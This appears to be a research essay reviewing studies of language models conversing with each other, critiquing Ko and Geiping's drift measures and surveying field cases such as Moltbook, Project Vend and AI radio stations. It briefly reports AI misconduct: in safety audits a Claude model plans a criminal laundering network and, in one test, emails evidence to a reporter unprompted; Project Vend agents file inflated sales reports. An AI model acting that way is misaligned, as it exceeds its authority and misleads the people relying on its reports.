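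Contraction averages 23.6% across the 17 rows Ko and Geiping report, with no interval given for the average. It ranges from −1.3% (−11.9 to 9.0) for Grok and Gemini to 68.0% (63.5 to 72.2) for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The interval includes zero for four rows.

The 17 rows contain only 16 distinct pairs, because Grok and Qwen appear in both orders. Counting that pair once raises the average contraction slightly, to 24.4%. A more important limitation is that GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, while the other six models were paired with one another in every combination. Ko and Geiping call GPT-4.1 nano highly malleable, but their narrow interval for its pull reflects only variation between topics, so it can't show how the model would respond to Haiku or Grok. In their conclusion, they instead give GPT-4o mini as the example of a malleable model, although its pull is the third lowest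 of the seven.

### Between the endpoints, but far from the line

Ko and Geiping write in the conference abstract that mixed-play endpoints usually fall between the two self-play regions. At least 98% of each model's endpoints have a pull between 0 and 1, but most are far from the line, with drifts near 0.8.

Haiku's average figures show how far. A pull of 0.266 and a drift of 0.734 put an endpoint at

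√(0.266² + 0.734²) ≈ 0.78

of the self-play distance from Haiku's own self-play endpoint, and 1.04 from its partner's. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 1.02 and 0.98. Its mixed debates end about as far from both self-play endpoints as those are from each other.

Much of this drift isn't caused by the partner. A model's debates on different topics already end in different places. To estimate how much drift this produces, Ko and Geiping replace a model's mixed endpoint with its self-play endpoint from another topic. This gives an average expected drift of 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real debates. The difference of 0.065 is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005).

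Nearly all of the excess comes from Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, the three models whose self-play debates end closest together. For Grok, Nemotron and Haiku, the drift is almost exactly what ordinary variation would produce. The comparison may be a little too strict, since a second debate on the same topic would probably end closer to the first than a debate on another topic does.

### A pull that appears without any influence

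Ko and Geiping make no such comparison for partnerward pull, where it matters even more. Suppose that A's self-play debates end at −1 or 1 by chance, and B's always end at 0. A then debates B, ignores everything B writes, and again ends at −1 or 1 by chance. Half the time, A ends at the same point as in self-play, for a pull of 0, and half the time it ends on the opposite side of B, for a pull of 2. The average pull is therefore 1, even though B had no influence.

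This is regression to the mean. If one of A's self-play debates happens to end in an unusual place, A's next debate will probably end somewhere more typical. B's endpoint is usually in that direction too, so A seems to have moved towards B.

The self-play spreads make it possible to estimate how large this effect could be. If all of a model's variation between topics were chance, its expected pull with no influence would be roughly

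W(A) / (average squared distance between A's endpoints and B's)

where W(A) is A's spread in self-play. The apparent dominance of B over A would be about W(A) − W(B), divided by the same average distance, so a model with a compact self-play region looks dominant even if neither model affects the other. These are upper limits. If a topic reliably brings a model back to the same place, less of the variation is chance and the effect is smaller.

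The published numbers allow this calculation for every pair that includes Gemini, the most compact model:

| Gemini's partner | Gemini's reported dominance | Possible without influence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 0.332 | up to 0.50 |
| Nemotron | 0.157 | up to 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.245 | up to 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.396 | up to 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.484 | up to 0.33 |

Gemini's dominance over Grok and Nemotron may therefore not be real. The other three results go against the bias, so those partners may influence Gemini more than reported.

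The bias explains little of Haiku's position. Haiku's self-play region is wider than those of Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, so the bias works against Haiku in those three pairs. Nemotron's region is a little wider than Haiku's, but that could account for at most about 0.11 of the 0.538. With Grok, the bias is close to zero.

GPT-4.1 nano's malleability looks weaker because up to 0.55 of its 0.665 pull could appear without any influence. Up to 0.35 of GPT-4o mini's 0.364 dominance over it could also appear without influence. The 68% contraction is better evidence that these two models affected each other, because models that ignored each other would show roughly no contraction.

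Contraction is also hard to interpret, because the two final messages come from the same debate while the self-play endpoints come from separate debates. If both models in a debate on zoos end up writing about elephants, their messages will be close even if each keeps its usual style. With repeat runs, a researcher could compare A's final message from one run with B's from another. If the contraction mostly disappears, the models had converged on a subject within each conversation rather than on a common style.

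### Averaging before or after measuring

Ko and Geiping calculate each measure for every topic and average the results. They also tried averaging each model's endpoints over the topics before calculating the measures. This raised the mean contraction from 23.6% to 44.0%, lowered the mean off-axis drift from 0.817 to 0.550, and reversed the sign of dominance in 7 of the 17 rows.

On a typical topic, the models end 23.6% closer together than their self-play endpoints on that topic, while their average positions come 44.0% closer. Averaging removes the variation between debates that keeps the models apart on individual topics.

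Ko and Geiping base their claims on the topic-by-topic results because averaging across topics first cancels some of the movement. This is a good reason when measuring contraction and drift, but a weaker one for dominance, because averaging also cancels most of the chance variation that produces a false pull. For Grok paired with Gemini, averaging reduces the pull possible without influence from as much as 0.65 to about 0.16. The averaged result may therefore be the better one in some of the seven reversals. Listing the reversals would show whether they mostly involve pairs with very different self-play spreads.

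### Traits that pass between partners

Distances don't show what a model picks up from its partner. Ko and Geiping therefore compare a model's trait scores in mixed-play with its scores in self-play, using the same language model as the judge. The table shows the average change in a model's partners:

| Partners of | Commentary on the conversation | Flattery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.151 | −0.040 | −0.076 |
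| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.003 | 0.097 | −0.109 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.002 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.025 | −0.041 | −0.278 |
| Nemotron | 0.035 | −0.020 | 0.167 |

When debating Haiku, models devote 15 percentage points more of their messages to commenting on the conversation than in self-play. No other model raises its partners' share by more than 4 points. The commentary also increases faster over the debate than in self-play. Haiku's partners concede more too (up by 0.098) and devote less of their messages to developing earlier points (down by 0.228).

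Flattery follows a similar pattern. The three models that flatter most also raise flattery in their partners, and the three that flatter least lower it slightly. Agreement fits the pattern less well, since Qwen's own agreement score is fairly high but its partners agree less than they do in self-play. The table has no confidence intervals, so the smaller values may be noise.

These changes could mean that a model adopts its partner's habits, or only that it responds to what its partner wrote. In the debate on cell phones, Haiku questioned the consensus and then described a pattern in which Gemini takes a position, Haiku complicates it, Gemini absorbs the complication, and the discussion becomes more abstract. Gemini agreed and wrote that they had reached "increasingly elevated and aspirational territory". A model can hardly answer a question about the conversation without commenting on it.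 To test whether Gemini has adopted Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation, a researcher could count only the comments Gemini makes after messages in which Haiku doesn't comment on it.

Some stylistic features are easier to interpret. In selected pairs, Haiku's partners began to use more bold text, refer to their role as an AI, and write about ending the conversation, even where these were rare or absent in self-play. A model can reply to a message containing bold text without using any itself, so this looks more like imitation. But these pairs are examples chosen for a figure. In another example from the figure, Gemini became more appreciative when paired with Qwen.

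The published example of flattery passing from one model to another is less convincing. By the end of a debate on school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini had mostly stopped debating and were calling each other's commitment and thoughtfulness inspiring. Ko and Geiping attribute this to Gemini. However, GPT-4o mini flatters about as much as Gemini on average, and when it talked to itself about medical marijuana, the conversation ended with similar compliments.

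### Opinions

After every turn, Ko and Geiping asked each model to rate six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For free college, the statements were "I support tuition-free public college", its opposite, and two arguments for each side.

In mixed-play, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral answers, whichever side they had been told to believe. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. Grok stayed strongly supportive, which fits its supportive answers when it had no assigned side.

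The drift to neutral could mean that the models moderate each other, but models may also soften their positions in any long debate, including one with a copy of themselves. The stance comparison can't rule this out because it compares mixed debates with self-play that had no assigned sides. Comparing the mixed debates with self-play debates that do have assigned sides would test this explanation.

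The questionnaire may also fail to distinguish neutrality from agreeableness. The statements come in pairs, one for and one against, so the scoring presumably reverses the ones against. If so, a model that strongly agrees with all six statements averages 3, the same as one that is neutral on all of them. This is worth checking because the drift occurs in the three families that flatter most. Separate averages for the statements on each side would distinguish the two.

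Models can also keep different opinions while their endpoints converge. Ko and Geiping note that Grok's paths become similar to its partners' paths, although their stances still differ. "I support free college" and "I oppose free college" share a subject and most of their words, and many embedding models place such sentences close together. Closeness in embedding space is therefore poor evidence that two models agree.

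### A ritual shared by Claude and Grok

The measures so far describe a model's movement relative to two known endpoints. A pair could also produce something that neither model does with a copy of itself. A conversation in the February 2026 post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* may be an example. It paired a Claude Sonnet model with Grok (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, according to a reader's list of the files).

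Claude suggested an experiment in which Grok would describe a colour nobody had seen, one that "vibrates at the frequency of mutual recognition". Grok named it "synchroil". The two models wrote a five-clause covenant to honour the colour, held a "rite of encoding", and wrote a text meant to pass the ritual on to any AI that read it. Claude then warned that they were repeating and amplifying their own output, and suggested stopping. Grok agreed, also in the language of the ritual. At the end of the excerpt, the models send each other a wave emoji between black squares, then the same line with the words "Synchroil rests."

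The covenant and the rite don't appear in the published descriptions of either model's self-play, but some related habits do. In self-play, Grok 4.1 Fast also invents cosmic words, and other Claude models examine the conversation they are having and end with single emoji. These habits may have combined here, with Claude's interest in shared experience giving Grok's wordplay a subject and Grok's enthusiasm keeping Claude from stopping sooner.

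This one conversation isn't enough to establish that the ritual is an attractor of the pair. The reader's list includes five other mixed pairs, among them Grok with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3 Flash, but the post describes only this one in detail, and the author may well have picked it because it was unusual. Pairing different models also doesn't generally make conversations more varied. When Kong and colleagues mixed three model families in one conversation, the range of meanings did not widen.

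Running the pair again several times would show whether the models invent rituals regularly or did so only once. A new shared theme should appear in the numerical measures as high contraction and large off-axis drift in both models, as in the worked example, where both endpoints moved sideways in the same direction. The drift would also have to exceed each model's ordinary variation.

### Identifying influence

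A better experiment would pair every model with every other, in both speaking orders. In debates, each model should also argue both sides, because a model could otherwise seem influential when it just had the easier case. With seven models, this comes to 21 pairs × 2 speaking orders × 2 side assignments × 20 topics × 3 repeat runs = 5,040 debates, or about 200,000 messages at 40 per debate. Four models and ten topics would need 720 debates.

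Each model also needs at least two self-play runs per topic. One run from each model defines the line between their endpoints, and the other is the starting point for measuring that model's movement. A model unaffected by its partner then has an expected pull of about zero, because chance variation in the starting point no longer affects the line.

The most useful addition would be a scripted partner. The harness would replay messages from model B's self-play on the same topic, regardless of what model A writes, so any movement would come from A. A second script of plain arguments written by people would show how A behaves with any partner other than a copy of itself.

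Suppose A's pull towards B is 0.30 with the plain script, 0.45 with B's script and 0.50 with the live model. Most of the movement, 0.30, would then come from A no longer having its own output echoed back. Reading B's text would add 0.15, and B's responses to A would add only 0.05. If the pull with the live model were 0.80 instead, B's responses to A would add 0.35, the largest share.

A script won't answer A's questions, and a model like Haiku might comment on the mismatch. The researcher should therefore choose scripts with few questions and answers, run several for each topic, and check how often A remarks that its partner isn't listening.

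## Whether the results hold outside the test set-up

Real use adds a task, a human, tools, outside information and a reason to stop, any of which could interrupt a loop between two models. For example, an agent (a model that software lets act on its own) that runs a shop has stock to order, customers who complain and a web browser that returns real prices.

The table lists settings that have some of these, ordered roughly from most artificial to most ordinary. "Same attractor" means the output ends up at the theme and tone known from self-play. "Related drift" means the output narrows or escalates but ends up elsewhere.

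| Setting | Task | Human involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model auditing another | Yes | None | Same attractor in about 13% of tests |
| A model playing a user | At first | None | Related drift |
| Imitation of a forum for AI agents | No | None | Same theme |
| The public forum itself | Set by owners | Owners steer the agents | Related drift, with themes of unclear origin |
| Radio stations and a shared group chat | Yes, or self-chosen | Some | Related drift |
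| Two agents running a shop | Yes | Customers and staff | Same attractor, or very close |
| People chatting with ChatGPT | Usually | Half of the conversation | Neither |

### A task that runs out

Anthropic also found the spiritual state in automated safety tests of Claude Opus 4. In these tests, an auditor model gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Claude entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of the interactions. Anthropic had seen no other comparable state.

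In the printed example, the auditor tries to elicit dangerous behaviour. Claude first plans a criminal network with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering. Midway, it writes that they have fulfilled the system's purpose by understanding it, and it ends with the characters for "one", "nothingness" and "emptiness", and a title of the Buddha.

This is the same attractor, so a task doesn't always prevent it. But the 13% rate includes conversations that continued after the task was done, because the audits ran for a fixed number of turns and an auditor that finished early would go on talking to Claude more open-endedly. For example, if 15 of 100 auditors finished early, and 12 of those conversations turned spiritual along with one of the other 85, the overall rate would be 13%, but the rate in audits that stayed on their task would be about 1%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of audits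 or the turn at which each task ended, so the real split is unknown.

### A model playing the user

When one instance played a user in the MATS runs, Grok still escalated and Claude drifted into long goodbyes. Neither conversation became mystical, so both count only as related drift.

The model in the user role wrote like a user but had no outside information to add. The Grok instances discussed a video game that nobody was playing, and they gave the number of deaths to one boss as 62 in one message and 78 in another. One instance also claimed to have watched a video clip. A real player would have had an actual count and could have objected when the assistant got it wrong. These runs suggest that drift doesn't require two models in the assistant role, but they provide little evidence about conversations with people.

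### Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, although people configure and steer them. The MATS author grouped some of its posts and found a cluster mostly about consciousness. Posts about consciousness were among the most upvoted.

The author then built an imitation forum from Moltbook's main prompts and a small part of its data. After turn 20, Claude agents were writing about the cosmos becoming aware of itself "symphonically", a theme already known from Claude Opus 4. They also kept repeating the phrase "one late-night conversation at a time".

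Agents on the real forum rarely have conversations that long. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the forum's first two weeks. Direct replies to posts made up 93.8% of the comments, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in only about 1% of cases. Most consciousness posts on Moltbook therefore can't come from the slow drift that the imitation produced.

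Human prompting could explain them. The software behind the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li measured how regularly each account posted:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li scores accounts by how irregularly they post, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treats accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this rule and 54.8% were human-influenced. The first post about consciousness came from an irregular account. After a security breach closed the forum for 44 hours, the share of content about consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0%, which Li takes as a sign that people had been keeping the topic going.

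That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Irregular posting can come from an unreliable computer, and a person who triggers a post doesn't necessarily choose its subject. Li also describes the restart inconsistently, saying in one place that human-operated accounts return first because every agent needs a manual login, and in another that scheduled agents return first because they don't need one. The share of posts about consciousness could also have fallen without anyone losing interest. If the number of these posts per day had stayed the same while the total grew by a factor of two and a half, their share would have dropped from 10.2% to about 4%.

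The forum's instructions and voting also make its posts harder to interpret. Agents read an instruction file that suggests subjects, including life as an AI. Only 2.5% of posts matched its suggestions, but they averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest. These subjects are therefore far more common among the most upvoted posts than among all posts.

Consciousness doesn't dominate the forum as a whole, either. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists consciousness and identity together as one of six main themes, which also include code infrastructure and economic activity. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) identifies 118 topics, and three of the ten largest consist of formulaic commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. It attributes the forum's religious language to prompts, coordination among the agents, or possibly both.

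There is better evidence that individual agents narrow over time. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied 30,076 agents that posted regularly between January and June 2026. For each agent and week, they calculated the average cosine distance between its posts and comments. This distance fell by 0.013 per week over an agent's first four weeks, while Reddit users showed no such decline. Of the 2,612 agents they could follow for at least four weeks, 65% had a downward trend, but it was statistically significant for only 13%.

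The decline adds up to about 0.05 over four weeks. In the group followed for eight weeks, the average distance was 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for Reddit users, so four weeks of drift can't explain most of the gap. This matches Kong and colleagues' comparison with Reddit.

The agents' posts hardly became more alike. The distance from an agent's posts to the most similar posts by other agents fell by an average of 0.0024 per week, and it trended downward for fewer than half of the agents. This may be why *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the forum, Moltbook, as a "dynamic equilibrium", in which the average content settles quickly but individual posts remain varied. Each agent can write about a narrower range of subjects without the forum's overall range narrowing.

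Owners may affect how varied their agents are. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners and found that those with more varied agents were no more likely to have changed their set-up. But among the owners who had made a change, 39% of those with more varied agents had most recently adjusted the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6% of the others. One owner they interviewed noticed that his agent kept responding to the same material about food prices, so he widened its scope to finance. New material may therefore matter more than frequent attention, but the survey is small and can't show what caused the difference. All its respondents also owned agents that were already more distinctive than average.

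### Agents left running for months

Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents run small businesses, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 a radio station each (*We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, all four started with the same prompt and $20, and controlled their programmes, money and contact with listeners.

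In *Four AI models ran autonomous radio stations for five months*, lukaspetersson reports that one station became a protest broadcaster, one collapsed into repetitive ritual chanting, one was full of corporate jargon and one produced quiet, poetic material. The chanting and the jargon resemble endings from self-play, but a presenter mostly continues its own output and has no partner to answer.

With one station per model, the differences could also be due to chance, since two runs of the same model can end differently. The models probably changed during the experiment too. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 later, so an earlier model must have run Claude's station for the first months.

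The AI Village puts several agents in a group chat and gives each a computer with internet access. The agents have worked there every weekday since April 2025, usually towards a goal that the organisers set (AI Digest, *How the AI Village works*). In one week, the organisers let them pick their own projects and urged them not to sleep or wait. AI Digest reports that about nine agents began day 322 by working on the same task, a standard piece of interface text for a framework of guardrails. In June 2026, the agents in one chat room made 253 web pages documenting every minute of a three-hour event (AI Digest, 2026). A language model wrote AI Digest's summaries of these events, so the details may be wrong.

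The guardrails project resembles GPT-5.2's habit of refining frameworks in self-play, and GPT-5.2 was one of the agents involved. But the agents could see one another's work, and the instruction to keep busy may have encouraged this kind of output. The agents didn't always converge when they had a choice. The goals listed in Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* range from philosophical conversations with humans to a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day.

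The clearest case in a working business is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude ran a small shop at the company's office. In the second phase, an agent called Claudius managed the shop and another, called Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave the agents a channel for discussing business. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence".

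The published messages still contain a sales report. Cash announces "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and then reports that revenue went from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius answers with more capitals and a list of "ultimate" achievements. The word "eternal", references to infinity, and emoji are also common in Claude Opus 4's self-play, and Anthropic points out the similarity in a footnote. However, Cash and Claudius are louder than the Opus 4 conversations that Anthropic printed, which end in short, quiet lines.

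The conditions at night were probably close to self-play, because both agents ran on the same underlying model and few customers or staff are likely to have written to them. Their shared habits also affected business decisions, since Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic eventually solved the problem of the nightly conversations with "more aggressive prompting". It doesn't report how many nights went this way or which Claude version was running, so the case shows that the attractor can appear in a deployment with goals, tools and customers, but not how often.

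### People and ChatGPT

If a model can pull another model towards its favourite themes, it might do the same to a person. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, offers some evidence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The May 2026 study covers eight languages, with up to 5,000 conversations in each. It measures how far speaker B adapts to speaker A's use of a word or type of word:

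adaptation = P(B's reply contains it, given that A's message does) − P(B's reply contains it)

If ChatGPT uses "budget" in 5% of all its replies but in 50% of its replies to messages containing "budget", its score for that word is 0.45.

| English conversations | Common nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT adapting to users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users adapting to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
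| People adapting to people | 0.103 to 0.132 | 0.020 to 0.036 |

In all eight languages, ChatGPT adapted its use of function words (words like "the", "not" and "with") to its users more than they adapted theirs to it. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other.

The requests themselves may account for part of the noun score, since a model that edits a paragraph about budgets has to repeat "budget". But in one of the comparison collections, people giving technical support adapted no more than the people asking for it, so the roles alone don't produce such a gap. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) also found strong adaptation with other models. They had 16 versions of Gemma and Llama take over one speaker's turns in existing human dialogues, and the models often matched the previous message's length and words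 more closely than the original speaker had.

A model that follows the user may keep conversations with different users different, which would make a common attractor less likely in chats with people. But a model that follows too closely can also amplify what the user says. If a user shows a slight interest in cosmic unity, the model may respond with slightly more enthusiasm, and the user may then write more about it. The conversation could drift a long way even if the user adapts no more than people normally do.

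Blevins's study neither proves nor rules out shared drift. Its measure can't detect such drift because it compares each reply with the message just before it, and it tracks nouns and function words rather than themes. Blevins found no consistent change in adaptation as conversations went on, but points out that a steady rate of adaptation can still bring two speakers closer over time. The conversations were also short, with at most ten messages from each side, and the ChatGPT versions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

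### Hidden disposition or unusual input

Self-play may expose dispositions that tasks normally hide. This would follow from Scott Alexander's explanation that Claude always leans slightly towards certain subjects but a user's question keeps it on topic. Bowman and Fish describe something similar for Claude Opus 4. Bowman called the bliss state the default outcome but said that prompts steering the models towards something else prevent it.

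On the opposing reading, the behaviour of two assistants with nothing to do predicts little because the input is so unusual. The MATS author's guess that long conversations move models away from the text they trained on fits this view. Bowman made a related point about safety tests. In one, Claude managed an inbox in which every email spelled out some wrongdoing, and it sent the evidence to an address beginning "investigative.reporter". Bowman took this for role play, since Claude would know that such an address is useless, and he considers transcripts like this "less predictive of real world behavior than we might think". Two AIs left alone together is also a science fiction scenario, so the bliss conversations may contain some role play too.

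If self-play exposes dispositions, idle agents running different models in the same deployment should each drift towards the themes of their own model's self-play. The drift should get stronger the longer the agents go without outside information. When a new version's self-play changes, its behaviour in deployments should change with it. If self-play is just an unusual input, the themes should depend on the deployment's prompts and subject matter, and knowing how a model's self-play ends shouldn't help predict them.

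Project Vend supports the disposition reading, at least for Claude models from 2025, because the theme appeared again in a setting that nobody had designed to produce it. The audits also support this reading, but more weakly. Moltbook is consistent with either reading. None of these cases shows that the attractor matters in ordinary chats, where the user keeps supplying new material.

### Measuring it in the field

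A field study needs a base rate for how often the theme occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic screened 250,000 real conversations for signs of extreme happiness in Claude Opus 4's messages and found 1,787. It placed 3.87% of these in a cluster about philosophical explorations of consciousness. That gives a rough base rate of about 69 conversations, or one in 3,600 of those screened.

This figure leaves out calm spiritual talk and includes conversations in which the user raised the subject. It also mixes short and long conversations. If only 2,500 of the 250,000 conversations had reached 50 turns, and all 69 cases were among them, the rate in long conversations would be 2.8%. A useful base rate must therefore account for conversation length.

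A company that runs pairs of agents on real work could settle much of the dispute from its logs. It would randomly assign two models whose self-play conversations end differently, such as a Claude and a GPT model, to the same job. For every message, software would count the messages since the last outside input, such as a customer's question, a tool result or a new document. A judge that doesn't know which model wrote the text would then label stretches of conversation, using themes taken from new self-play runs of both models.

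The base rate would come from stretches with fewer than five messages since the last input, and the test sample from stretches with more than 30. A sample of 2,000 from the long stretches would contain 0.6 cases on average if the rate were still one in 3,600, and about 20 if it were 1%. If the sample contained none, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 0.18%.

If 1% of 2,000 stretches were real cases, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary stretches would add about 20 false cases to the 20 real ones. People would therefore have to read every flagged stretch, but there would be only about 40 per model.

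If the drift comes from the models' own dispositions, Claude's themes should appear in Claude's long stretches and GPT's themes in GPT's, both well above the base rate. If both models drift to the same theme, the deployment is the more likely cause. To test whether the lack of outside information causes the drift, the company could have the software post a routine update, such as a stock count, after 15 quiet messages in a random half of cases, then compare how often the theme appears in the next 15 messages between the two halves.
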